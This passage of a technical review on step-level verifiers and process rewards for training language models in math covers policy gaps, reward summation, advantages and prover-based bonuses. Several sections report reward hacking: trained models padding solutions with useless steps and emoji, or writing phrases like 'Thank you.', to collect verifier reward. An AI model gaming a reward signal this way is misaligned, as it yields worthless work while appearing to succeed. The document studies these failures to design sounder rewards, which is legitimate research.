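| Prefix ends with | Base policy's value | Strong solver's value | Verifier trained on both |
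|---|---|---|---|
| The shared line | 0.22 | 0.978 | 0.60 |
| The correct expansion | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| The slip | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.19 |

The slip lowers the mixed score by 0.41, although it lowers the base policy's chance of success by only 0.18 and the strong solver's by 0.02. The rest of the drop occurs because a slip is evidence that the base policy is writing. The base policy makes five out of six slips in the data, so the average after a slip is mostly the base policy's value. For the same reason, the score falls by 0.12 on average when the base policy writes this step and rises by 0.12 when the strong solver does, even though each policy's own advantages average to zero. Wording that identifies the weaker model could lower the score in the same way without affecting the mathematics.

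When step labels come from fresh rollouts, the weights depend on which model writes the completions. Math-Shepherd sampled its solutions from two models but used a single completer to finish them, so its soft labels estimate one policy's value regardless of which model wrote the prefix. If a coin toss picked the completer each time instead, the slip's expected soft label would be 0.50, the plain average of 0.04 and 0.96. If each model completed its own prefixes, the expected label would again be 0.19. A dataset's description therefore needs to specify which models wrote and completed the steps, and how writers and completers were paired.

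### Pessimistic scores from a weak student

In *GLoRe*, Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues at Meta (2024) encountered the policy gap in the opposite direction. They wanted to locate the first wrong step in a solution so that another model could repair it from there. They considered an outcome verifier trained on a "student" model's solutions, and recognized that its intermediate scores estimate the student's value. If the student nearly always fails at division, the verifier gives a division problem a low score before the student has written a line. Treating the first score below 0.5 as an error would then flag correct steps. The verifier may be right about the student, but it is too pessimistic about what a better solver could do from the same step.

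They therefore gave each step a hard label based on eight of the student's completions, as Math-Shepherd did at about the same time. Like Math-Shepherd's labels, these target the probability of success within eight attempts, which lies between the student's own value and V*, the value under an optimal policy. Havrilla and colleagues describe the target as V* itself.

Two adjustments changed the target further. If a step was positive, the team made all earlier steps positive too. This is correct for V*, because an optimal policy at the earlier prefix could write the same steps, so V* can never rise along a solution. It would be wrong for the student's value, which rises whenever the student gets past a step it usually fails. The team also counted a completion as successful only if it used the intermediate results already computed. This tends to exclude completions that ignore a wrong number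 and start again. An optimal solver could do that, so this moves the labels away from V* and towards step correctness.

The table compares the outcome verifier with the relabeled verifier, both built from Llama-2 models. SVAMP's word problems are easier than GSM8K's.

| Test set and model size | Step accuracy, outcome verifier | Step accuracy, relabeled | Final-answer accuracy, outcome verifier | Final-answer accuracy, relabeled |
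|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 7B | 74% | 79% | 82% | 79% |
| GSM8K, 13B | 73% | 81% | 85% | 80% |
| SVAMP, 7B | 77% | 78% | 75% | 74% |
| SVAMP, 13B | 85% | 87% | 82% | 79% |

The step accuracies favor the relabeled verifier because the team made the test labels with the same hard-label rule as that verifier's training labels. Repairing solutions is a more independent test. On GSM8K with the 13B model, repairs starting from the step flagged by the relabeled verifier fixed 28.3% of the wrong solutions, compared with 26.2% for the outcome verifier. With the 7B model, the figures were 21.1% and 18.2%. The outcome verifier was still better at judging final answers, and the team kept it for choosing among solutions.

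Havrilla and colleagues also tried to correct the pessimism by training an outcome verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each problem. The verifier then gave every question roughly a 50% chance of success at the start, but its step accuracy on GSM8K was no better, at 73% and 74%. Balancing the data raised the weak student's scores but did not make them match a stronger solver's.

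### Labels on another model's solutions

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, needed a verifier to guide search with PaLM 2. They first trained one on PRM800K, which contains human labels on solutions by GPT-4, and found the data largely ineffective. Even best-of-N selection could exploit the verifier's mistakes. They suspected that GPT-4's solutions were too different from PaLM 2's. They then used Math-Shepherd's method with completions from PaLM 2 instead of paying people to label new solutions. The resulting scores were meant to estimate PaLM 2's own value function.

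Snell and colleagues hypothesize that the difference between the models' solutions caused the problem, but their change of method could not test this because it changed both the solutions and the labels, replacing correctness labels with rollout labels. If unfamiliar solutions were the problem, it was a form of verifier error. Correctness labels don't depend on a rollout policy, so they can't have the kind of policy gap that Qiao and colleagues describe.

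The Qwen comparison also gives evidence that PRM800K can carry over to other models. The verifier trained on it was the best at locating errors, although none of the solutions came from GPT-4. However, locating errors is a different task from choosing answers. A direct test of the hypothesis would train one verifier on GPT-4's steps and another on PaLM 2's, with PaLM 2 completing both sets.

### A fixed verifier and an improving policy

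Reinforcement learning creates a policy gap even when the verifier starts with the right model. Suppose a verifier has learned the value of the initial policy π₀ perfectly, and training has since produced the policy πₜ. The verifier's error is now

$$V^{\pi_0}(s)-V^{\pi_t}(s)$$

If training has worked, the fixed verifier's scores are usually too low. Suppose the base policy in the fraction problem learns to check its answers, and its chance of success rises from 0.40 to 0.90 after the correct expansion and from 0.04 to 0.60 after the slip. The verifier still gives 0.40 and 0.04, so it scores the slip as almost certain to lead to failure, although the trained policy recovers from it 60% of the time.

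In that example the scores still favor the right step, but with the two routes from earlier they would not. A verifier built for the weak model gives the short route 0.10 and the long route 0.50. If the model then learns to divide by fractions and reaches the strong model's success rates, the short route becomes the better choice, at 0.95 against 0.90. Rewards based on the old scores would keep discouraging the short route.

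Step scores are safer to reuse after a small policy update. At any prefix, the gap between the old and new policies' values cannot exceed the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of completions. But completions are long, so slight changes in each token's probabilities can add up to a large difference by the end.

The verifier's error can also grow, because the improved policy writes prefixes unlike those in the verifier's training data and because reinforcement learning favors steps that the verifier overrates. This makes staleness hard to identify from results alone. For example, the decline of Math-Shepherd's verifier after reinforcement learning could come from an outdated value function, unfamiliar prefixes, or overrated steps.

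Fully updating the verifier requires new completions from the current policy. Recalibrating only the output layer on a few hundred problems, as Park and colleagues did, takes less work, but they tested it on fixed models, not one still in training. A verifier of step correctness does not need new labels merely because the policy has become better at finishing solutions, but it may need them once the policy starts producing steps unlike those the verifier was trained on.

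## What happens when step scores are added up as rewards

A verifier's scores can be perfectly accurate and still work badly as rewards. Best-of-N selection and beam search only compare scores, but reinforcement learning maximizes the sum of a solution's rewards. If each step's reward is its score, every extra step with a positive score raises the total.

In the fraction problem, the line 5x = 2(3x − 7) has a value of 0.22 under the base policy. Copying the line presumably leaves the chance of success unchanged, so the copy earns another 0.22. Five copies earn 1.10, more than the outcome reward for a right answer. All these scores are correct, so a more accurate verifier would not stop copying from being rewarded this way.

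### Padding that earns reward

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, where they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO. A right answer earned 5 points, and each step also earned its verifier score, which was at most 1. They built the verifier with Math-Shepherd's method, using hard labels from eight completions per step.

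Rewarding only final answers raised the model's accuracy on MATH from 24.9% to 30.6%. When the team added the step scores, accuracy was 11.2% after one pass through the training data and fell further in later passes. The model had learned to write many short, useless steps. When asked for the tenth term of 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, it wrote "Understand pattern" (score 0.98) and "Find known numbers" (0.97), and eventually single words and emoji. The whole response earned 146.42. One emoji scored 0.20, so 25 of them would have earned as much as a correct answer.

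The team also scored artificial solutions that contained nonsense steps or repeated text. Some of these solutions still received higher rewards than the originals when the team subtracted a fixed penalty for each step or divided the scores by the number of steps.

Two other changes worked better. The first, called Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so no step can earn a positive reward. The second, called Delta, pays each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step earns only the outcome reward. If fₖ is the score after step k of a K-step solution, the verifier rewards from step k onwards add up to

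$$(f_k-f_{k+1})+(f_{k+1}-f_{k+2})+\dots+f_{K-1}=f_k$$

The sum no longer grows with the number of later steps. The table gives accuracy on MATH for the model's most likely answer and for answers sampled at random.

| Reward during training | Most likely answer | Sampled answer |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Final answer only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Plus an outcome verifier's score | 30.6% | 27.1% |
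| Plus summed step scores (after one pass) | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Plus clipped step scores | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Plus differences (Delta) | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Plus both changes | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Clip and Delta prevented the collapse, but they improved accuracy little over rewarding final answers alone. Across six models, using both changed the accuracy of the most likely answer by between −0.4 and +0.9 points and raised the accuracy of sampled answers by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

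Summed scores do not always cause a collapse. Math-Shepherd also rewarded every step, and its models improved. The two experiments used different models, data and training settings, so comparing them doesn't show what prevented padding in Math-Shepherd.

Delta also leaves some incentive to pad when the scores come from hard labels. In the fraction problem, the mean hard label from eight completions drops by 0.23 on average when the base policy attempts the expansion, but doesn't drop when it copies the previous line. Each step still earns its own score, so copying earns more on average than attempting the expansion. A true value function would score the two equally on average.

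### The minimum in place of the sum

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) kept the raw step scores but used their minimum instead of their sum. They trained their verifier on PRM800K's correctness labels, which suit a minimum because one wrong step makes a solution unsound.

Their method, PURE, gets close to the minimum by giving low scores most of the weight:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i$$

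Here rᵢ is the score of step i, and a smaller T gives more weight to the lowest score. With scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 and the team's setting of T = 0.1, the third step gets 99.9% of the weight. The new rewards add up to about 0.10, while the original scores add up to 1.8. Each step gets credit for its own new reward plus all later ones, so the worst step and every step before it each get about the lowest score, and later steps get almost nothing.

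Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a response that has three planning steps and six solution steps, some of them wrong. Before any baseline is subtracted, summing the step scores gives credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 to the planning steps and negative credits to all the solution steps. Training on this signal teaches the model to plan without solving anything. Under PURE, all nine credits are negative, and the first wrong step gets the largest reduction.

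They then trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems. When they used the sum of the step scores, training of the 7-billion-parameter math model collapsed after 25 updates. After 80 updates, its average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%. When they used the minimum step score instead, training remained stable for more than 200 updates.

| Model | Before training | All final answers, no step scores | Step scores only, minimum | Step scores plus 10% of final answers |
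|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Training with step scores also took about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. The largest gain in the table came from combining step scores with some final answers, which put Qwen2.5-Math-7B 5.0 points ahead of training on final answers alone. But 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, a benchmark of only 40 problems. The accuracies also come from the best saved checkpoint of each run.

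When the reward is the exact minimum of the step scores, padding a response with extra steps can never raise it, but leaving steps out can. Models trained on step scores alone eventually learned to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. In one run this happened after 270 updates, when accuracy fell sharply while the reward rose. The verifier gave these harmless phrases high scores because it reads from left to right and has no information that the response is about to end.

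Checking final answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this failure in the main experiments, but it did not rule out others. When the team doubled the step rewards for Qwen2.5-7B, the model began producing long, repetitive responses that still passed the answer check at update 361, and training collapsed by update 365. Gadetsky and colleagues likewise found that the model they were training quickly exploited a supervised step verifier when they used it as a reward. Such failures were rarer and milder with their unsupervised verifier, but they still occurred.

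Cheng and colleagues compared the minimum with a sum of raw scores, but not with a sum of differences. When a score estimates a value, summing differences has a mathematical justification that taking the minimum lacks.

### Advantages that add up to the outcome

Take a solution with steps a₁, …, a_T. Write s₀ for the problem and sₜ for the prefix after step t, and let μ be any policy. For text, the advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it, so

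$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}A^{\mu}(s_{t-1},a_t)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[V^{\mu}(s_t)-V^{\mu}(s_{t-1})\right]=R-V^{\mu}(s_0)$$

When the step advantages are summed, every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel. The sum is the finished solution's outcome reward R minus μ's value at the problem before any steps. All solutions to a problem share that starting value, so ranking them by summed advantages ranks them by outcome, whether μ is strong or weak.

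The table works this out for the fraction problem, starting from the line 5x = 2(3x − 7).

| | μ = base policy | μ = strong solver |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the starting line | 0.22 | 0.978 |
| Correct expansion, right answer | 0.18 + 0.60 = 0.78 | 0.002 + 0.020 = 0.022 |
| Slip, wrong answer | −0.18 − 0.04 = −0.22 | −0.018 − 0.960 = −0.978 |
| Difference between the solutions | 1 | 1 |

Copying a line adds zero in either column, as long as the copy doesn't change the chance of success.

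Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, use a more general result that also covers tools and other sources of randomness. If J_R(π) is the expected outcome reward of a policy π, and J_A(π) is its expected total when each step earns its advantage under μ, then

$$J_A(\pi)=J_R(\pi)-J_R(\mu)$$

The last term doesn't depend on π, so the policy that earns the most advantage in total also has the best expected outcome.

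The cancellation requires that later rewards count as much as earlier ones. With a discount of 0.9 per step, raising the score by 0.5 and then undoing the gain earns 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05 for no progress. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), on robot manipulation, warns that simple increments can reward a robot for staying in a safe but unfinished state. Potential-based reward shaping fixes this by building the discount into the difference. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) gives its standard form, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any score of a state, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount.

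The last score in the sum also has to be the true outcome reward. With a learned verifier f, the differences add up to f(finished solution) − f(problem), so training favors finished solutions that the verifier scores too highly. Replacing the last score with the true outcome reward corrects the ranking of solutions, even if all the intermediate scores are wrong.

*Tev* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, gives a reward of 1.25 for a success and up to 0.25 for partial progress in a failure. This reward can favor a less successful policy. A policy that succeeds 50% of the time and nearly finishes the task whenever it fails would average close to 0.75, while one that succeeds 59% of the time but achieves almost nothing in its failures would average about 0.74.

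### Summed Q-values can favor the worse solution

Q-values do not cancel in this way. Suppose a solution has two steps and its outcome reward is a grade between 0 and 1. The first step is either L or R. After L, the two possible second steps earn grades of 1 and 0. After R, both earn 0.9. The policy μ chooses uniformly at each step.

The Q-value of L is then 0.5 and that of R is 0.9, so μ's value at the start is 0.7.

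| Solution | Outcome reward | Summed Q-values | Summed advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, better finish | 1 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 |
| L, worse finish | 0 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | −0.2 − 0.5 = −0.7 |
| R, either finish | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 |

The best solution goes through L, but summed Q-values favor R because they count μ's poor chances after L as well as the actual outcome. With summed advantages, those poor chances lower the score for the first step to L, but reaching the better finish adds the same amount back. The summed advantages equal the outcome minus 0.7 in every row.

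Jia and colleagues make the same point with a larger loss in their seventh theorem. For some tasks and policies μ, maximizing summed Q-values loses at least 1/3 of the highest possible outcome reward. In their example, one first step leads to finishes with outcome rewards of 1 and 0, and the other to finishes with rewards of 2/3 and 1/2. The policy μ always picks the worse finish, so the first steps have Q-values of 0 and 1/2. Adding the reward of the better finish gives totals of 0 + 1 = 1 and 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6. Training therefore favors the second route and ends with an outcome reward of 2/3 instead of 1.

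Both examples depend on graded outcomes. If answers are either right or wrong and every solution has the same number of steps, a policy that perfectly maximized summed Q-values would still give right answers, because every prefix with a positive Q-value has at least one successful continuation, and taking it would raise the total. But the sum can still rank a wrong solution above a right one. A wrong solution with Q-values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 gets 1.8, while a right one with 0.1, 0.2 and 1 gets 1.3. If the model can also choose how many steps to write, it can raise its total by padding the solution.

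### How errors in the advantages affect the guarantee

In practice, the advantages have to be estimated. The sixth theorem by Jia and colleagues limits how much outcome reward a policy can lose as a result:

$$\text{loss}\le 2H\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}}+\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$$

The loss is the gap in expected outcome reward between the trained policy and the best possible policy. H is the number of steps. The statistical error ε_stat is the mean squared error of the estimated advantages on some set of data. The optimization error ε_alg is how far the trained policy falls short of the highest possible sum of estimated advantages. The coverage factor C is the largest ratio, over all policies and steps, between how often a policy takes a step and how often the data contain it. (The printed theorem leaves ε_stat outside the square root, but the proof bounds a squared error, so it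 belongs inside.)

C can be very large for text because a prefix contains everything written so far, so covering the last step means covering the whole solution. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss models that choose one token at a time. With ten steps and two choices at each, there are 1,024 possible solutions. If the data cover them evenly and a policy always writes the same one, that solution's last step is 1,024 times as frequent under the policy as in the data. Keeping the first term of the bound below 0.1 would then require a typical error of less than 0.00016 in each advantage. Actual losses may be much smaller than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will be.

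The coverage factor matters because training can move the policy towards steps where the estimates are inaccurate. Suppose a model that predicts advantages directly gives every copied line +0.05 instead of 0. If copied lines are rare in the data, this hardly affects the average error. But a policy that writes 20 of them gains 1 point, as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Computing each reward as the difference between two prefix scores, with the true outcome as the last score, avoids this particular failure because later rewards cancel any excess credit.

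### Same best policy, different training

The theorem also doesn't show that advantages make learning faster. It assumes we already have a policy that is nearly optimal for the estimated rewards, and finding such a policy is the hard part of training.

Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, usually weight each step by the rewards from that step onwards. If every step earns its exact advantage under μ, the weight on step t is

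$$\sum_{i=t}^{T}A^{\mu}(s_{i-1},a_i)=R-V^{\mu}(s_{t-1})$$

The subtracted value depends only on the prefix before the step, so it is a baseline. A baseline changes how noisy the updates are but not their average direction. Summed advantages therefore train the model, on average, in the same direction as the outcome reward alone.

Subtracting a baseline can lower or raise the noise. For the base policy at the line 5x = 2(3x − 7), the mean squared weight is 0.22 without a baseline. Subtracting the base policy's value lowers it to 0.17, but subtracting the strong solver's value of 0.978 raises it to 0.75. Both choices of μ have the same best policy, but using the strong solver would probably make training slower. If the training method also learns its own baseline, as PPO usually does, most of this difference disappears.

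Some methods, such as GRPO, give a whole solution a single weight. GRPO samples several solutions to a problem and compares each one's reward with the group average. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) shows that in this setting the summed differences reduce to the score of the final response, so there is no need to compute the intermediate scores.

Step scores can change the average update if each step gets its own credit. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) gives the example of a two-token response with credits of +1 and −1. The credits sum to zero, but the update pushes the tokens in opposite directions, which no single weight on the whole response could do. Such an update isn't guaranteed to improve the outcome, even if the total telescopes.

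The Delta reward credits each step separately. It subtracts scores in the opposite order from an advantage, so a step's weight includes that step's own score instead of only the score before it. The prover-based bonus of Setlur and colleagues also credits each step separately, using the step's advantage under a second policy.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that learning from total rewards alone can require exponentially more data than learning from the reward of each step. This result assumes that the environment provides genuine step rewards, whereas advantages estimated from rollouts come from the same final answers as the outcome reward.

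## Process advantage verifiers and progress measured by a second model

Training on a sum of advantages updates a model in the same average direction as training on final answers alone. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step only with its own advantage, measured under a second policy called the prover. They call a verifier that predicts this advantage a process advantage verifier (PAV). Earlier step verifiers trained on rollouts had improved reinforcement learning by only 1 to 2% over outcome verifiers, and the team suspected these step verifiers measured the wrong quantity.

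### Comparing steps from different prefixes

The team's first argument concerns beam search. In their example, the beam keeps two partial solutions. The base policy succeeds 60% of the time from the first and 30% from the second, and it writes three candidate steps for each.

| Step | Value of its prefix | Q-value | Advantage | Q-value plus half the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 | 0.75 |
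| 2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.525 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.05 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.225 |

Ranking by Q-value keeps steps 1 and 2 and drops step 4, even though step 2 lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55 and step 4 raises it from 0.30 to 0.50. Step 2 ranks higher only because its prefix already had a higher chance of success. Adding half the advantage to the Q-value puts step 4 ahead of step 2, as does any weight on the advantage above 0.2.

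The example doesn't prove that dropping step 2 is right. If the base policy finished each kept solution once, the probability of at least one correct solution would be 1 − 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.865 for steps 1 and 2, but only 0.85 for steps 1 and 4, so Q-values are the right measure for that purpose. Keeping step 4 may still be better because the search continues selecting steps, and solutions from different prefixes are less likely to share a flaw the verifier has missed. Setlur and colleagues accept that ranking by Q-value doesn't hurt on every problem, and that it is least likely to hurt when the beam is unlimited.

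### A bonus for one step at a time

Their proposal, for both search and training, is to score a step by its effective reward:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\alpha A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

Here π is the base policy, μ is the prover and α sets the size of the bonus. Beam search ranks candidate steps by their effective reward. Reinforcement learning weights each step's update by its effective reward, so a step with a high effective reward becomes more likely.

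The base policy can't usefully be its own prover in reinforcement learning. With μ = π, the effective reward becomes

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\alpha\,[\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)\,]=(1+\alpha)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\alpha V^{\pi}(s)$$

The last term is a baseline, so it has no effect on the average update:

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\,V^{\pi}(s)=V^{\pi}(s)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=0$$

The remaining update is the outcome-only update multiplied by 1 + α, which a larger learning rate would also give. In the fraction problem with α = 1, the effective rewards of the correct expansion and the slip are 0.58 and −0.14. They differ by 0.72, twice the difference of 0.36 between the two steps' Q-values.

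This argument does not apply to beam search, which ranks steps from different prefixes against each other, so subtracting each prefix's value changes their order. In the table above, the base policy's own advantages were enough to keep step 4. But even in beam search, a base policy that almost always fails is no use as a prover, because its advantages are close to zero everywhere.

Using a different prover helps in training only if each step's credit excludes later bonuses. Setlur and colleagues exclude them by averaging each bonus over prefixes generated by the previous version of the policy. The update can then make a step more likely because of its own bonus, but not because it leads to prefixes where later bonuses are larger. If each step were also credited with all later bonuses, the intermediate values would cancel, leaving the outcome-only update multiplied by 1 + α, regardless of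 the prover.

The difference is clearest in failed solutions. Suppose the prover makes four attempts with the base policy and submits a right answer if it finds one. Its chance of success is 1 − 0.78⁴ = 0.63 at the line 5x = 2(3x − 7), 0.87 after the correct expansion, and 0.15 after the slip. The table shows the prover's advantages in two solutions that both end with a wrong answer.

| Failed solution | Bonus for the expansion step | Bonuses for all later steps | Sum |
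|---|---|---|---|
| Correct expansion, later mistake | +0.24 | −0.87 | −0.63 |
| Slip, never repaired | −0.48 | −0.15 | −0.63 |

The sums are equal, so a reward based on them treats the two failures alike. Crediting each step separately encourages the correct expansion even though the solution failed. Setlur and colleagues consider this the method's main benefit, because the model keeps writing useful early steps before it has learned to complete a solution from them.

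### Which provers help

A prover that always succeeds or always fails gives every step an advantage near zero. The team therefore looks for a prover whose advantages differ between the steps that the base policy writes. Such a prover might still give higher advantages to steps that are worse for the base policy, so they call a prover complementary if it separates the base policy's steps without opposing the base policy's own advantages too strongly.

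Their Theorem 3.1 puts this into a bound. It assumes exact values and a policy with a separate adjustable probability for every step at every prefix. After one small update with learning rate η and α = 1, the theorem puts the gain in the base policy's average value at no less than

$$C\eta\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big(A^{\mu}(s,a)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big(A^{\mu}(s,a)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

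where C is a positive constant. In words, the guaranteed gain is larger when the prover's advantages vary more across the base policy's steps, and when they agree more with the base policy's own advantages.

The proof in the appendix reverses a sign when it combines the update rule with an earlier inequality, so it doesn't establish this bound. Expanding the same update directly shows that changing the choice of step at one prefix raises the base policy's value there by about

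$$\eta\,\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big(A^{\pi}(s,a)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big(A^{\mu}(s,a)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the gain from outcome rewards alone. The second is the prover's contribution, which is large only if the prover's advantages vary together with the base policy's. The informal advice mostly holds, but variation in the prover's advantages brings no immediate gain by itself. If the base policy is equally likely to succeed after either of two possible steps, preferring one leaves its success rate unchanged for now, even if the prover's advantages for the two steps differ greatly. The benefit can come only later, if the base policy learns to finish from the better step.

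Best-of-K policies, such as the four-attempt prover above, are a convenient family of provers. If the base policy's Q-value is Q, the best-of-K policy's is 1 − (1 − Q)^K, which equals the mean hard label from K completions. The table gives these Q-values for the fraction problem.

| K | Q-value of the correct expansion | Q-value of the slip | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
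| 32 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Going from one attempt to four doubles the gap, but with 100 attempts it almost disappears.

For two steps with Q-values of 0.90 and 0.80, allowing four attempts shrinks the gap from 0.10 to 0.0015. A best-of-4 prover therefore gives most of the bonus to steps at prefixes from which the base policy usually fails, and very little to steps at prefixes from which it usually succeeds. A larger learning rate can't reproduce this shift between prefixes.

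When the base policy's Q-values are around 1/K or less, best-of-K multiplies the differences between them by up to about K. Setlur and colleagues infer from their theorem that improvement can grow with K². In the direct expansion, the prover's contribution grows only linearly with K, because the base policy's own advantages don't change.

A prover can also be weaker than the base policy. Suppose the strong solver from the fraction problem is the model in training and the weaker policy is its prover. The same step is better under both policies, but the gap between the two steps is 18 times as large under the prover, so the solver would learn to avoid the slip much faster. The benefit is small in this case, since never slipping would raise the solver's success rate only from 97.8% to 98%.

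A weak prover can do harm when a different method works better for it than for the model being trained. In the earlier example of two routes, the short route is 5 points better for the strong model but 40 points worse for the weak model, which is bad at division. With the weak model as prover, the short route's lead in effective reward is 0.05 − 0.40α. Any α above 0.125 makes this lead negative and trains the strong model to take the worse route.

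Jia and colleagues proved that using any policy's advantages as rewards preserves the best policy, but their result covers advantages summed over a whole solution, so it does not apply here. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that maximizing cumulative process rewards also maximizes the outcome only if every action that is worse for the outcome ranks below the best ones. The effective reward violates this condition in the two-route example.

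### Learning a hidden sequence

The team first tested the idea on a task small enough that they could compute the values almost exactly. A small network generates ten tokens from a vocabulary of 15. The reward is 1 if a hidden sequence, such as 3 6 0 3 5, appears among them and 0 otherwise.

The provers follow a fixed rule. Whenever the latest tokens match the beginning of the hidden sequence, a prover gives the right next token a weight equal to the prover's strength and gives all other tokens equal weight. If each of the other 14 tokens has a weight of 1, a prover of strength 10 picks the right token 42% of the time, and one of strength 100 picks it 88% of the time.

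The network started out imitating a policy of strength 5, which on the same assumption picks the correct token 26% of the time. It would write five correct tokens in a row from a given position only about once in 800 attempts, so the outcome reward is nearly always 0. A prover can reward the first correct tokens long before the network completes the sequence, because each one raises the prover's chance of completing it.

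With a prover of strength 10, the network reached 100% accuracy in 350 training iterations. (The conference version of the paper gives the figure as fewer than 1,000.) With outcome rewards alone, it needed more than 10,000. Only provers with strengths between 8 and 15 helped. After 100 iterations, the chance of at least one success also grew five times as fast with the number of samples for the network trained with the prover as for the one trained on outcome rewards alone.

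This result supports the claim that a prover can be too weak or too strong. It doesn't show that a prover weaker than the initial policy can help, since all the useful provers were stronger than that policy. Using near-exact advantages also removes the verifier's errors, which are unavoidable in real mathematics problems.

### Beam search with Gemma models

For the main experiments, Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH. For each of these base policies, they collected over 300,000 prefixes and used 20 completions per prefix to estimate the policy's chance of success from that point. They then trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to predict that chance.

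A best-of-K prover needs no further rollouts. The team put the predicted chance of success before and after the step into the formula for K attempts and took the difference. So the main search experiments use no separate "second model". The bonus is computed entirely from the base policy's estimated values and changes how the search uses them.

The search sampled three next steps for each partial solution in the beam, ranked them by effective reward, and chose the final answer by predicted outcome. The best weight α was 0.5 for the two smaller models and 0.2 for the largest. Weights from 0.2 to 0.6 all performed better than Q-values alone.

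The paper states its gains over outcome-based methods differently in different places. The table follows the 2024 version, except for the gains by model size, which come from a figure in the conference version. The paper's text gives the accuracy gains as percentages, but its plots show them as percentage points.

| Gain | Abstract | Body |
|---|---|---|
| Search, accuracy | more than 8 | 8 to 10 |
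| Search, compute efficiency | 1.5 to 5 times | 5 to 10 times in the text; 5, 2 and 1.5 times for 2B, 9B and 27B in the figure |
| Reinforcement learning, accuracy | more than 6 | more than 7 |
| Reinforcement learning, sample efficiency | 5 to 6 times | 6 times |

The paper's text reports a 10-fold efficiency gain in search for the 2B and 9B models and a 5-fold gain for the 27B model, after accounting for the extra sampling in beam search. The figure shows lower numbers, and the paper doesn't explain why.

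These gains compare beam search using the effective reward with ranking up to 128 finished solutions by an outcome verifier, so they include the benefit of search itself. Using the effective reward only to rank 128 finished solutions from the 9B model improved accuracy by about 4 points. In a closer comparison, with beam search using Q-values alone, the team reports that adding the prover's advantage made the search eight times as compute-efficient. It also raised the chance that the final beam contained at least one right answer, as one would expect if the advantage keeps a wider range of solutions in the beam.

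Another of their results suggests that part of the benefit comes from correcting the verifier's errors. At each step of solutions by the 9B model, they predicted the final outcome by checking whether a score was above a threshold. Predictions from the effective reward were wrong less often than those from the predicted Q-value, especially at early steps. No score that depends only on the prefix can predict the outcome better than the true chance of success, so the predicted Q-values must have had errors that the change from the previous step partly corrected.

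Among best-of-K provers for the 2B model, best-of-4 gave the highest accuracy at every beam size, ahead of both best-of-2 and best-of-32. This matches the pattern in the fraction problem, but the best K depends on how often the base policy succeeds.

The team also used the three Gemma models as provers for one another, with a beam size of 16. The 9B prover was best for the 2B base policy, and the 27B prover was best for the 9B one. For the 27B base policy, the 9B prover did better than the 27B model itself. The conference version describes these provers as best-of-4 versions of the three models. This result is the main evidence from search that a weaker prover can help a stronger base policy, and it comes from only one combination of models.

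### New solutions or repeated completions

With a fixed labeling budget, researchers can sample either more solutions, which gives the verifier more varied prefixes, or more completions from each prefix, which makes the labels less noisy. Setlur and colleagues varied this split for the 9B model with a best-of-4 prover and a beam size of 128. Sampling more solutions than completions per prefix worked better with a small budget, while the reverse worked better with a larger one.

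Variety probably matters most at first because a verifier can't learn about kinds of prefixes that are missing from its training data. Once the data cover the common cases, each new solution adds less and label noise becomes the main problem.

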